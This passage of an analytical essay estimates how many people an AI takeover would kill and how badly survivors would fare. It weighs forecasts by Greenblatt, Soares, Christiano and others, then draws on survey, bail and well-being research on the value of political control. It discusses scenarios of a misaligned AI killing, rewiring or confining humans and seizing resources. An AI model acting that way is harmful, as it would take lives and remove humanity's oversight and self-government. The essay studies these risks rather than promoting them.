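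Counting rewired people as dead moves harm from λ to *d*. Suppose a takeover kills 50 people out of 100, rewires 10 and leaves the other 40 with a loss of 0.2 each, and suppose that being rewired is as bad as dying. By Greenblatt's definition, *d* is 0.6 and λ is 0.2, so the average severity is 0.68. If an analyst counts only bodily deaths, *d* is 0.5 and the average λ among the 50 survivors is 0.36, which also gives an average severity of 0.68.

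Mixing the two methods miscounts the harm to the ten rewired people. Combining Greenblatt's *d* with a λ that also includes rewiring counts it twice and gives 0.74. An analyst who counted only bodily deaths and believed the rewired people when they said they were happy would miss it and get 0.58. Greenblatt thinks rewiring is unlikely, so the correction to his own figure is probably small.

### Whether an AI would care even slightly

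This estimate is hopeful largely because it gives an 85% chance of a small motive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think an AI built in a hurry is unlikely to have one. On the book's website, in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, they argue that some horses survived the arrival of cars because they were still useful or because people loved them. Humans could not stay useful to a superintelligence, so they would have to rely on its caring about them. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they add that it would have to care in a specific way. An AI might be drawn to something that resembles human life without wanting to preserve the humans who already exist.

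A reader of Greenblatt's notes puts the chance that an AI would care about people even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. This reader argues that if developers could make an AI care about people for their own sake, they would probably have prevented the takeover. Replacing 85% with 15% in Greenblatt's method would lower the chance that a small motive exists and is enough to about 12%, and would put *d* near 90%.

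Another objection is that an AI could care "a little" about humans living and still always choose the resources it would gain by not sparing them, since even a billionth of everything it could reach might be a whole galaxy. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches rather than putting 1% toward apples. Greenblatt replies that by "a little" he means a willingness to give up a tiny share of one's resources, however large that share is in absolute terms. He thinks people have this kind of motive, since few would kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. Whether training would produce it in an AI is an open question, and human behavior is weak evidence about that.

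Soares had a similar debate in 2023 with Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI. Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that an AI completely indifferent to people would destroy them. Christiano replied that a takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions, but he put the chance closer to 50% than to 99%. He noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods they doubt exist. He thought people were more likely to die because AI systems were fighting each other, or because a weak AI could not be sure of winning without killing them.

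Soares replied that his post was only about an AI completely indifferent to humans. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but expected it to build an improved imitation, which he would not count as survival. So the two disagreed partly about what an AI would want and partly about what would count as survival.

In other guesses from 2023, Christiano gave a 22% chance of AI takeover and an 11% chance of a takeover that kills most people, which implies that half of takeovers would kill most people. He said this fraction was fairly close to his estimate of the share of people killed. He warned readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure.

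### Few deaths or nearly everyone

An average death toll of 50% could mean that a takeover typically kills about half of humanity, or that half of takeovers kill everyone and the rest kill no one. Levin, who responded to Greenblatt in 2026, expects something closer to the second pattern.

One of Levin's reasons is that people would fight back. If they saw the oceans heating up, they would either defeat the AI early or become such a threat that it exterminated them. Another is that societies tend to hold out until they collapse. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians until it loses. Levin also compares takeovers to airliner accidents. Most of these accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill a third or a half of the passengers. Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would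 calmly weigh the pros and cons, since current systems that defy people often seem to have slipped into an irrational or malicious persona.

The airliner comparison is the least convincing of these. Everyone on a plane suffers the same impact, but people in a war or an epidemic live in different places and have different defences. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population. Greenblatt also points out that human coups usually kill few people, and that their leaders often intend this. A critic answers that coup leaders need people to rule over, but an AI would not. Greenblatt replies that rulers of mineral-rich countries need very few of their citizens, yet coups there are not massacres.

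Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence wipes out humanity or keeps only a tiny fraction alive in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. From these estimates, Levin calculates that a takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation.

That figure seems to leave out bloodless takeovers. If half of people die on average in the middle group, the first two groups contribute 33 percentage points of expected deaths (29 + 4) out of a combined probability of 37%, and 33/37 is 89%. This calculation excludes the other 63%, including any takeovers in which almost nobody died. If 10 of those 63 points were takeovers without deaths, *d* would fall to 33/47, or 70%. With 20 such points it would be 58%, not far from Greenblatt's figure.

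The pattern of deaths also affects λ. In the takeovers where Greenblatt expects survivors, about a third of humanity dies on average, so many survivors would be grieving and living in a badly damaged economy. Most of the survivors Levin expects would come from takeovers with hardly any deaths. An analyst who uses Levin's *d* should probably use a lower λ, provided λ covers those takeovers.

### Other estimates

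An older approach starts from past events instead of arguments about what an AI would want. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), collected comparisons such as the effect of humans on other species, the power of governments and the consequences of earlier inventions. Estimates based on these comparisons put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2070 between 0.01% and about 17%, with averages from 0.03% to 4%. Estimates of the share of human resources that AI would control were much higher, between 5% and 60%, with averages from 16% to 26%.

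This suggests that AI could gain a great deal of control without killing everyone, but dividing one number by the other does not give *d*, because control here means a share of resources and could include control by AI that serves people well. The gap between the two numbers also depends on what AI is compared with. In the comparison with newly capable species, the weighted averages are similar, with about 7% of other species going extinct and the newcomer taking about 6% of resources. Most of the gap comes from comparisons with organisations, inventions and present-day AI.

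More recent figures are inconclusive. In May 2026, in the discussion under Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, the philosopher William MacAskill estimated a more than 50% chance, and perhaps 80% or more, that the human species would outlast 2100 after losing power. He argues that sustaining the species would take a tiny fraction of the solar system's resources, so only a few AI systems would need to care a little. But a species can survive with a few thousand members, so an 80% chance of survival is compatible with a *d* of anywhere from about 20% to nearly 100%. Like Levin, another participant finds death rates below 5% or above 95% more plausible than 35%.

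The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. This figure isn't an estimate of *d* either, because the question includes disasters without a takeover and leaves out takeovers with few deaths.

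Christiano returned to the subject in September 2026, when he joined OpenAI's board (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He writes that "most people could die" if people permanently lose control of superintelligence, but he doesn't estimate what share would.

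### What would be left for the survivors

Survivors might live on an intact Earth, in shelters on a ruined one, or as uploads, which are digital copies of brains running on computers. Greenblatt estimates that leaving Earth habitable would take the most resources from the AI, though probably still less than a billionth of what it would eventually have. Shelters would take less, and uploads might take only about a trillionth.

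An AI that cares just enough to keep people alive might keep them in shelters and let the oceans boil. The argument that lowers *d* is therefore also a reason to expect a high λ.

Greenblatt says in the comments that the AI would give up almost none of its resources by giving humans an entire star after a few decades. The shelters could then be a brief hardship for humanity as a whole, but the average person alive today has about 40 years left. Unless medicine improved greatly, they would spend most of the rest of their life in a shelter.

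Uploads are harder to place on the scale. One commenter thinks most people would choose a comfortable digital life over a bare shelter. Another expects many religious people to find digital life more frightening than death, which would put their λ above 1. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a grimmer possibility in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, where an AI keeps preserved brains or digital records as relics, which would not really be survival.

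Others are more hopeful. MacAskill thinks that in most futures where humans lose power, people in general feel "pretty fine with it", though they may still have lost something. A participant in the 2023 discussion of Christiano's guesses expected many people to live fairly reasonable lives in about half of the takeovers he imagined.

Those two remarks are about as close as this debate comes to estimating survivors' quality of life. Greenblatt doesn't say how likely survivors would be to live in shelters rather than on an intact Earth. Neither he nor the others estimate survivors' incomes, health, freedom of movement or lifespans, which an analyst would need to set λ.

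### Whether the number should change anyone's decisions

Greenblatt thinks that, on what he calls typical worldviews, learning that a takeover would kill 25% of people instead of 90% should not much change what people do, because humans would lose power in either case and the long-run future would probably be much worse. Christiano similarly says that his concern about AI risk would be about the same whether the chance of billions of deaths was 10%, 50% or 90%.

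That makes sense for someone whose main concern is the distant future, since a takeover could ruin it even if nobody died, but *d* matters in a calculation that counts only people alive today. If only deaths count, raising *d* from 25% to 90% makes preventing a takeover 3.6 times as valuable. If λ is 0.2, it becomes 2.3 times as valuable. The difference nearly vanishes only when λ is close to 1, which means losing power is almost as bad for a survivor as dying, and most people who call *d* unimportant have not argued that. Bostrom's suggestion that people alive today might tolerate a misaligned superintelligence also depends on many of them surviving it.

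The fatality share also affects which precautions are worth taking. Greenblatt notes that some measures could reduce deaths from takeover attempts without preventing an eventual takeover. Better defences against engineered pandemics might be one. Suppose the chance of takeover is 10%, λ is 0.2, and such a measure lowers *d* from 50% to 40%. For people alive today, the measure is worth as much as lowering the chance of takeover from 10% to about 8.7%. If λ were 1, it would be worth nothing, because the people it saved would be as badly off as the dead.

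A participant in the 2023 exchange between Christiano and Soares argued that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the universe. A false claim that everyone will almost certainly die could therefore frighten them into supporting policies they would otherwise reject. Soares replied that people often say they have these priorities but would probably change their minds if they thought about it.

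## What people give up to keep control and political rights

As of late 2026, no published survey appears to have asked people how much income, health or lifespan they would trade for human control of AI. The nearest evidence comes from laboratory participants who gave up small sums to make a decision themselves, defendants who paid to stay out of jail, and survey respondents who chose between imaginary societies with and without free elections. An analyst can turn each into a rough λ, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumptions.

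### Keeping a decision

People may want to make a decision themselves because they expect to make it better. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tested whether people also value making the decision for its own sake. Participants first stated the minimum effort a partner would have to put into a project before they would hand over control of it. At that level of effort, keeping control and giving it up were equally attractive to them. Each option amounted to a gamble with known odds and prizes, so the researchers later asked them what each gamble was worth with no decision attached. The large majority of participants put a higher value on the gamble that came with giving up control, which means they had been sacrificing money to keep it.

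Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, measured a similar preference with a quiz. Participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a question correctly, and separately said how likely each was to succeed. They bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, compared with 56.4% if they had cared only about money. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

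If people would give up the same share of their consumption for life to keep control of their lives, the logarithmic formula gives a λ between 0.03 and 0.05 for someone who consumes 20 times the minimum needed to survive. That assumption is very doubtful, because the quiz was short and little depended on it, and some people may simply enjoy winning by their own knowledge. A person might give up a tenth of a small prize for that enjoyment but not a tenth of her income for anything like it.

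The closest laboratory evidence on AI comes from a 2016 experiment in which people refused to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could have some small effect on the result. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* describes this experiment and also cites evidence that people dislike others affecting their payoffs at all. If a little influence is enough to satisfy most people, the first bit of control is worth much more than the rest. An AI ruler could then keep people fairly content by letting them adjust a few details, and most of the loss would come from having no influence at all.

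### Paying to stay out of jail

Defendants awaiting trial face a more serious choice, involving real money. They must post the bail a court sets or wait in jail. Researchers can learn something about how much defendants value freedom from how many stop posting bail when it rises. Abrams and Rohlfs (2011), in *Optimal Bail and the Value of Freedom*, used this approach on data from a randomized bail experiment in Philadelphia. They estimated that the typical defendant would pay roughly $1,000 for 90 days of freedom.

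That is about $4,060 a year. A $10 million VSL spread over 40 years is $250,000 a year, so λ would be about 0.016. By this measure, spending the rest of one's life in jail would be less bad than a moderate injury, which the Department of Transportation puts at 0.047.

The result is so low mainly because it compares a poor person's payment with a national average. Suppose a defendant lives on $10,000 a year. Paying $1,000 for 90 days takes about 40% of what he has to live on in that time. If average US consumption of $56,000 is 20 times the minimum, he consumes about 3.6 times the minimum, and the logarithmic formula gives

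λ = −ln(1 − 0.4) / ln 3.6 ≈ 0.4

The same payment therefore implies a λ of 0.016 or 0.4, depending on whose income the analyst uses. The higher figure is probably more realistic for life in jail. However, it relies on an assumed income for the defendant, and he might spread the cost by borrowing from relatives.

Neither figure measures the value of liberty alone. *Toward an Optimal Bail System* (Yang 2017) counts both lost earnings and the mental harm of confinement as part of the cost of losing one's freedom. A defendant who pays to get out may be paying partly to keep his job. He may also expect to be released soon anyway, or to go to prison after the trial whether or not he pays now.

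Payments for wrongful imprisonment avoid the problem of poverty, because the government pays. US federal law allows up to $50,000 for each year of wrongful imprisonment, or up to $100,000 a year if the person was sentenced to death. Divided by $250,000 a year, these amounts imply a λ of 0.2 and 0.4. But Congress chose them in 2004 without asking what any prisoner would have accepted, and the payments have to cover lost wages as well as lost liberty. States set their own amounts, and some have no compensation law.

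Jail is also a poor model for gentle AI rule. It takes away a person's home, work and daily contact with family, which survivors might keep. But a prisoner can hope to be released into a society that governs itself.

### Elections against income

For *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States in 2021 and 2022 to measure how much people value political rights. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between made-up options whose features vary at random. Each respondent compared seven pairs of societies. The societies differed in whether people chose the national government through free elections, the respondent's own income, average income, inequality, public health insurance, and whether effort or connections helped people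 get ahead.

Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed a society's rating. Dividing the effect of free elections by the effect of income gives the rise in income that would make up for losing free elections. That rise was 168% of average income in Brazil, 219% in the United States and 236% in France. An American with an average income would need to earn a little over three times as much.

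About a quarter of respondents preferred the society without elections when everything else was equal, most of them only weakly. For most people to choose that society, both personal and national income would have to be higher than in the society with elections, by an estimated 400% in Brazil and France and 500% in the United States.

All these numbers go far beyond the choices people faced. The personal incomes they were offered ranged only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average. That range is 45 percentage points wide, and the American figure of 219% is nearly five times that. It is based on the assumption that each extra dollar matters as much as the last, even after a person's income has tripled.

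*The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2026) reports a second survey that largely fixed this. The survey, carried out in the spring of 2025, covered about 2,000 people in each of six countries, 1,200 in Argentina and 800 in Singapore. Personal incomes now ranged from about 0.3 to 2.8 times the national average, and the societies also differed in how often people were afraid to walk alone at night. The median American now wanted a rise of 119%. The paper's introduction suggests a larger figure, but its detailed results put it between about 100% and 120%.

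Converting these answers to λ takes several more assumptions. Suppose the respondent has an average income, spends all of it and consumes 20 times the minimum, and that both the raise and the loss of elections last for life. If a rise in consumption of a fraction *y* would make up for the loss, the logarithmic formula gives

λ = ln(1 + *y*) / ln 20

The table's last column uses the other measure of well-being from earlier, 1 − 1/*c*, in which extra consumption adds little once a person is comfortable.

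| Country | Median income rise wanted | λ, logarithmic formula | λ, 1 − 1/*c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 170% | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| United States | 119% | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Mexico | 90% | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| South Africa | 80% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Philippines | 67% | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| India (urban) | 46% | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Singapore | 41% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| China (urban) | 27% | 0.08 | 0.01 |

For Americans, the choice of formula changes λ about ninefold, which is more than the difference between Argentina and China. λ also depends on the assumed minimum. A Chinese respondent who consumed five times the minimum, instead of 20 times, would have a λ of 0.15 under the logarithmic formula.

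The survey suggests that extra income soon stops making a society more attractive. Across the countries, going from a middle income to the highest incomes on offer made people about 20 percentage points more likely to choose a society. In the United States, free elections made people about 25 points more likely to choose one. An American on a middle income might therefore want more than a 119% raise to give up free elections, or might find that no raise was enough, even though λ was small.

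A comparison with safety also suggests a fairly low λ. In most of the countries, people valued going from frequent to rare fear of walking alone at night at roughly 95% of average income. Americans valued it more, about as much as free elections or slightly more. Frequent fear at night is a serious harm, but few people would say it takes away a quarter of the value of being alive. If that is right, the logarithmic figure of 0.26 for losing elections is probably also too high.

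Country accounts for over half of the variation that Adserà and colleagues could explain in how much people value elections, but less than a third for income or safety. People who thought their fellow citizens were not ready for democracy also valued elections less. Chinese respondents may have been cautious about endorsing free elections in an online survey, though the design made doing so somewhat less risky, since they could have preferred a society for many other reasons.

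### What people will trade elections for

The type of compensation matters as well as the amount. Chu, Williamson and Yeung (2025), in *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?*, asked about 1,000 people in each of Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States which of two imaginary countries they would rather be born and grow up in. The countries differed in ten ways. Replacing free and fair elections with another way of choosing leaders, such as a coup or hereditary rule, made people 14 to 21 percentage points less likely to choose a country. Making the country very dangerous instead of very safe reduced its chance of being chosen by 21 points, and making the respondent poor there instead of wealthy reduced it by 12.

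Respondents usually preferred a poorer country with elections to a richer one without them. But they generally chose a very safe country without elections over a very dangerous one with them. They were also more willing to give up freedom of expression, or courts and parliaments that could restrain the leader, than to give up elections.

An AI ruler that ended war and violent crime would therefore offer something that many people say they would give up elections to get. In the World Values Survey of 2017 to 2022, which Adserà and colleagues cite, more people chose freedom than security as more important in only five of over 60 countries. But most people do not live in a *very* dangerous country, so the extra safety might be worth much less to them than it was in the experiment.

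Chu and colleagues found similar preferences in all six countries, which is hard to reconcile with the large differences in the table. This may be partly because their survey described people only as wealthier or poorer than most, while the other survey gave amounts of money. The disagreement matters for a worldwide estimate of λ because an analyst can apply American answers to people in Asia only if preferences are similar in both places.

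Mortenson and Nisbet (2025), in *Benefit Seekers or Principle Holders?*, are more doubtful about Americans' commitment. In August 2024 they asked 623 people to choose between countries that differed in political equality, the rule of law, freedom of expression and economic well-being. People chose a country more than half the time if everyone's needs were met there, even if its laws favoured one group over another. Equal treatment under the law was not enough to make a country attractive if the respondent's own group was worse off there. Mortenson and Nisbet conclude that hardship weakens people's commitment to democratic principles.

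The experiment shows that economic well-being matters a great deal, but it is weaker evidence that poor people care less about their rights. Respondents would find a country where they would be poor less attractive whatever its laws, so their support for it would fall even if they valued equal laws just as much. Mortenson and Nisbet found that the features interacted statistically, but they acknowledge that they can't tell which one changed the effect of the other. They also didn't offer respondents specific amounts of money, so their results don't imply a price for rights.

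Voters seem even less committed to democracy in experiments where they choose between politicians. Many accept a candidate who breaks democratic rules if they like the candidate's policies. Adserà and colleagues point out that the violations in these experiments are usually minor, whereas their own respondents faced the complete loss of free elections. Both results could be right, and together they suggest that people might not resist much if they lost control gradually, in steps that each looked small. They are less informative about a takeover, which would remove everything at once.

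### How these choices differ from a takeover

Every loss in these studies was small, temporary or hypothetical. The quiz ended within minutes, the jail term lasted 90 days, and survey respondents only imagined losing elections. They were not told that the loss would be permanent, so they may have pictured an ordinary dictatorship that would eventually fall. Permanent AI rule would be worse than that if people care about regaining power or about how their descendants will be governed.

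Other differences could make the surveys overstate the loss. Respondents give up nothing by saying they would refuse a doubled income, and they may like to think of themselves as supporters of democracy. They may also associate a lack of elections with secret police and corruption, which might not exist under an AI that governed well.

The surveys also leave out much of what a takeover could remove. A person who loses free elections can still choose her job, join a religious group and argue with human local officials. The figures in the table cover only one political right. Adding the value from the quiz experiment would not fix this, because the two values may overlap.

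The samples are another problem. The surveys used online panels, and in China and India they covered only cities. Most of the defendants in Philadelphia had been arrested and had little money. None of these groups represents the world's population, and a takeover would affect all of it.

### Most people already have little political power

If AI takes control, survivors can lose only the power they would otherwise have had. According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), 74% of the world's population, or 6 billion people, lived in autocracies at the end of 2025. Only 7% lived in liberal democracies, where courts and parliaments, as well as voters, restrain the government. The figures come from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg that rates countries with the help of thousands of experts.

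About 28% of people live in closed autocracies such as China, and another 46% live in autocracies such as India, which hold elections that V-Dem does not consider free and fair. Our World in Data reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India's 1.4 billion people make up most of that fall. Yet Indian voters took away the governing party's majority in 2024, so they would still have some political power to lose in an AI takeover.

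Suppose that losing free elections for life has a λ of 0.26, as the logarithmic formula gives for Americans, and that only the 26% of people who live in democracies would lose anything. The world average is then 0.26 × 0.26, or about 0.07. If people in autocracies could otherwise expect to spend a quarter of their remaining years in a democracy, they would lose a quarter as much, and the average would rise to about 0.12. The average would be lower if some people in democracies were going to lose free elections anyway, which is a real possibility because 41% of the world's population lives in countries that V-Dem rates as becoming less democratic.

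How much people in autocracies would mind is less clear. *Popular Support for Democracy in Autocratic Regimes* reports, from surveys of tens of thousands of people in such countries, that rich and poor alike prefer democracy to autocratic rule. Lu and Chu, in *Trading Democracy for Governance*, used surveys covering 72 societies to ask who would give up democratic principles for practical gains. Respondents in Asia and North Africa were the most willing, and those in the United States and Latin America the least. In many authoritarian societies, most people did not put democratic principles first. So people there may well want democracy without being willing to give up much for it.

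Even in a democracy, one person's vote hardly ever changes the result. If a vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding a national election, and getting the better government would be worth $10,000 to the voter, her vote is worth a tenth of a cent to her. She could sell it for a dollar and come out ahead. But if everyone sold their votes to the same buyer, that buyer would control the government.

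The price of a single vote is therefore the wrong measure of what people would lose in a takeover. The surveys are a better measure, because they compare a society in which everyone can vote with one in which nobody can. A person may reasonably want a large raise before giving up elections altogether, even if she skips most of them.

### What individual answers leave out

Adding up what each person would pay works less well for valuing self-government than for valuing other shared goods, such as street lighting or clean air.

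Survey respondents compare a society with elections to one without them at the same level of income, safety and health care. Adserà and colleagues therefore interpret their results as the value of elections apart from any effect on those other features. But elections also help protect people's income and safety. Sen, for example, observed that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy. The survey results leave out the value of that protection, so an analyst has to add it separately, as part of the cost of insecurity.

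The survey questions also cover one country at a time, but a takeover would end self-government everywhere. People living under dictators today can sometimes emigrate, get help from abroad or point to a better-governed neighbouring country. A takeover would remove all these options, so the worldwide loss could be larger than the sum of what people in each country would pay to keep their own elections.

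It is unclear whose answer should count when people are asked what they would accept in return for AI rule. If the median person would accept double the income, almost half the population would still refuse. They could not opt out individually, as they could with an ordinary product, because no one can keep living in a self-governing society after everyone else has given it up. Averaging people's answers also understates the loss to those who care a great deal about elections, because the average includes people who care little.

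The philosopher Mark Sagoff has argued that people judge public questions as citizens asking what their society ought to do, not as consumers deciding what to buy for themselves. Someone who says no raise would make up for losing elections may mean that nobody has the right to give up elections for money. Treating that answer as a very high price misunderstands it, but leaving it out gives no weight to the people who feel most strongly.

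Collective self-government might also have value beyond its benefits to any particular person. Some people think the survival of a language is good in this way, even if its last speakers would be happy to use another. Adding up each person's losses would miss this kind of value, so an assessment limited to people alive today could include it only by counting their wishes for self-government.

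## Whether survivors would adapt, and whether their contentment would count

People who answered the surveys on elections were judging a loss they had not yet suffered. After ten years of AI rule, the same people might report being satisfied with their lives. An analyst who trusted those reports would conclude that people had misjudged how they would feel, and would put λ near zero. Another analyst could answer that people had lost just as much as they feared, and that satisfaction is the wrong thing to measure.

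### Turning satisfaction into a price

Economists can value a loss without asking anyone to name a price. They ask thousands of people how satisfied they are with their lives, then estimate how satisfaction varies with income and with the condition they want to value, holding other differences fixed. In a simple version,

satisfaction = *a* + *b* × ln(income) − *h* × condition + other factors

where *h* is the fall in satisfaction that goes with the condition. The rise in income that would make up for it depends on the ratio of the two effects:

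*y* = exp(*h*/*b*) − 1

If *h* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.4, for example, people would need about 65% more income.

*Happiness, Economy and Institutions* (Frey and Stutzer, 1999) provides figures for a political version of this calculation. It uses a 1992 survey of more than 6,000 residents of Switzerland, where the 26 cantons differ in how easily citizens can force a public vote on a law or on new spending. Frey and Stutzer scored each canton's rights from 1 to 6, and each extra point was associated with 0.116 more points of satisfaction on a ten-point scale. The predicted satisfaction of residents was 0.46 points higher in Basel Land, which had the strongest rights, than in Geneva, which had the weakest. That gap is larger than the 0.40 points separating people with a monthly income of 4,000 to 5,000 francs, adjusted for household size, from people with less than 2,000.

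Suppose those two income groups averaged 4,500 and 1,500 francs. Someone who moved from Basel Land to Geneva would then need about 250% more income to be equally satisfied, and the logarithmic formula would put λ at 0.42. That is hard to believe, because Geneva is a democracy and the same formula gave only 0.26 for Americans who imagined losing free elections altogether. The required increase is so large mainly because income has little measured effect on satisfaction, which inflates the income needed to make up for any other loss.

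Reading λ directly from the satisfaction scale avoids this problem. The average Swiss score was 8.2. If the lowest score, 1, is as bad as being dead, a fall of 0.46 takes away about 6% of the value of life, so λ is about 0.06. But nobody knows where on the scale life stops being worth living. If that point were 5, the same fall would take away about 14%.

Frey and Stutzer also asked whether people value having a say apart from the results it brings. Foreign residents live under the same cantonal policies as Swiss citizens but cannot vote on them. An extra point of democratic rights raised the share of completely satisfied people by 3.4 percentage points among citizens and 1.0 among foreigners. Frey and Stutzer attribute the difference, about two-thirds of the citizens' gain, to *procedural utility*, the satisfaction people get from taking part in a fair process. If they are right, an AI that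 gave people exactly the policies they wanted would still deprive them of most of the benefit of voting. But the survey included only 743 foreigners, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant in a direct test.

Later work has weakened the basic finding too. French-speaking cantons tend to have weaker democratic rights and less satisfied residents, so language or culture could explain the pattern. Frey and Stutzer's result held after an adjustment for language, but *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues, 2008) used newer data and found no robust relationship after a similar adjustment. *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?* (Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter, 2011) also found no substantial effect on life satisfaction. It did find some evidence that people were more satisfied with democracy in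 cantons that held more votes, but this had very little connection with their life satisfaction. People can apparently care about how their society is run without this showing up in how they rate their own lives.

### People who gained or lost political freedom

Losing a democracy resembles an AI takeover more than having fewer referendums does. In *Impact of Episodes of Regime Transformation on Subjective Well-Being*, Prati (2024) studied 166 countries between 2005 and 2021, when there were 22 changes from democracy to autocracy and 18 from autocracy to democracy. Neither kind of change had a clear and consistent effect on how people rated their lives or on their day-to-day emotions.

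The estimates in Prati's study are too imprecise to support its conclusion that regime change has no causal effect on well-being. Five years after a democracy ended, well-being was an estimated 0.03 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.51 lower to 0.45 higher. For someone who started at 5.5, a fall of 0.51 would mean a λ of about 0.09 if 0 is as bad as death. The data are therefore consistent both with no loss and with a loss nearly as bad as what the Department of Transportation calls a serious injury. Prati also held national income fixed, so the estimates leave out any harm autocracy does through the economy.

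Other researchers find that democracy does make people more satisfied. Loriente (2025), in *Democracy Does Cause Happiness*, compared age groups and survey years in over 110 countries, and found that people with more exposure to democracy were happier and more satisfied. They also had higher incomes and better health, which may account for part of the difference. *The impact of varieties of democracy on subjective well-being* reports a similar benefit in 144 countries.

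Evidence from people's memories points the other way. In *Living to tell the tale*, Álvarez and Ramos Palencia (2025) used the life histories of older people in fourteen European countries that had once been dictatorships. Leaving aside the first decade after the Second World War, people were at least as likely to place their happiest period under the dictatorship as under democracy. Placing it under the dictatorship was especially common in formerly communist countries, where the change of regime also brought economic collapse. Many of these people were young under the old regime, and they may remember their youth fondly without wanting that government back.

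### Adapting to lasting losses

Survivors' satisfaction might fall after a takeover and then recover. Researchers have studied this pattern, called hedonic adaptation, mostly in people who became ill or disabled. *Does Happiness Adapt?* (Oswald and Powdthavee, 2007) followed British people before and after they became too disabled to work. It estimates that those with moderate disabilities eventually regained about 50% of the satisfaction they had lost, and those with severe disabilities about 30%. The psychologist Richard Lucas analyzed the same data with a different statistical method and found essentially no adaptation.

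People seem to adapt to some losses more than others. In *Lags And Leads in Life Satisfaction* (2008), Clark, Diener and colleagues studied twenty years of German data. They could not rule out that people adapt completely to divorce or the death of a spouse, but they found that men adapted little to unemployment. If AI ended most paid work, as Kulveit expects, many survivors might never fully get used to it. Being out of work might hurt less, though, if nearly everyone else were too.

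Permanence can make adaptation easier. Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Happily Hopeless*, surveyed 71 patients whose recent bowel surgery had left them wearing an external bag. Over six months, patients with no hope of having the surgery reversed went from 5.6 to 6.9 on a ten-point quality-of-life scale, while those who might have it reversed went from 5.8 to 5.3. The sample was small and many patients dropped out, so the result is tentative. Smith and colleagues suggest that hope may keep people from coming to terms with a loss. If politics works the same way, people could become more content under an AI they could never remove than under a dictator who might fall. The permanent loss would then rank as milder on a measure based on satisfaction, although hardly anyone would choose it.

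Patients usually rate their own condition as less bad than healthy people expect, because they adapt to it. *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences* found a gap of 0.069 on the quality scale in a large group with chronic back pain. Health agencies disagree about whose ratings to use. The agency for England and Wales recommends the public's, while Sweden's prefers patients'. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the arguments in 82 articles and cautiously sided with patients, because patients know what the condition is like. Healthy people tend to focus on what an illness takes away and forget what it leaves alone. But patients may forget what full health made possible, and people who had lived under AI for decades might similarly forget what governing themselves was like.

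Patients can also be in good spirits and still badly want their health back. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes colostomy patients whose moods were similar to other people's. The median patient, asked to imagine having 120 months to live, would have given up 18 of them to be rid of the colostomy. An analyst would therefore set λ at about 0.15 based on that answer, but close to zero based on mood. In another study, many dialysis patients would have given up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys.

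Patients may only appear happy because they have lowered their standards for a good score. Loewenstein and Ubel tested this by having people with diabetes or emphysema rate 26 other circumstances, from dandruff to quadriplegia. The patients used the scale the same way healthy people did, which suggests that the recovery in mood is real. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that people care about things mood doesn't capture, including the range of activities open to them. Political freedom could easily be one of those things.

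### Reasons to distrust contentment

The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about adaptive preferences, wants that shrink, without the person noticing, to fit what they are allowed to have. The title comes from the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they were sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately choosing to want less, as a monk does. A survivor who stopped caring about elections because there would never be another one would be adapting as the fox did.

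Sen applied the point to poverty, citing a 1944 survey near Calcutta, after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the country. Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a village in southern India who had no reliable clean water but did not think of themselves as unhealthy. After a government programme taught them about their situation, they began to demand better, and their satisfaction presumably fell even though their conditions had not got worse.

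These examples show that people can be wrong about their health or unaware of their options, but they leave open whether a well-informed survivor who is happy without a vote is making a mistake. Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment about an "experience machine" raises that harder question. The machine would give its users any experiences they liked while they believed they were living a real life. Nozick expected people to refuse to spend their lives in it, which would mean they want more than pleasant experience.

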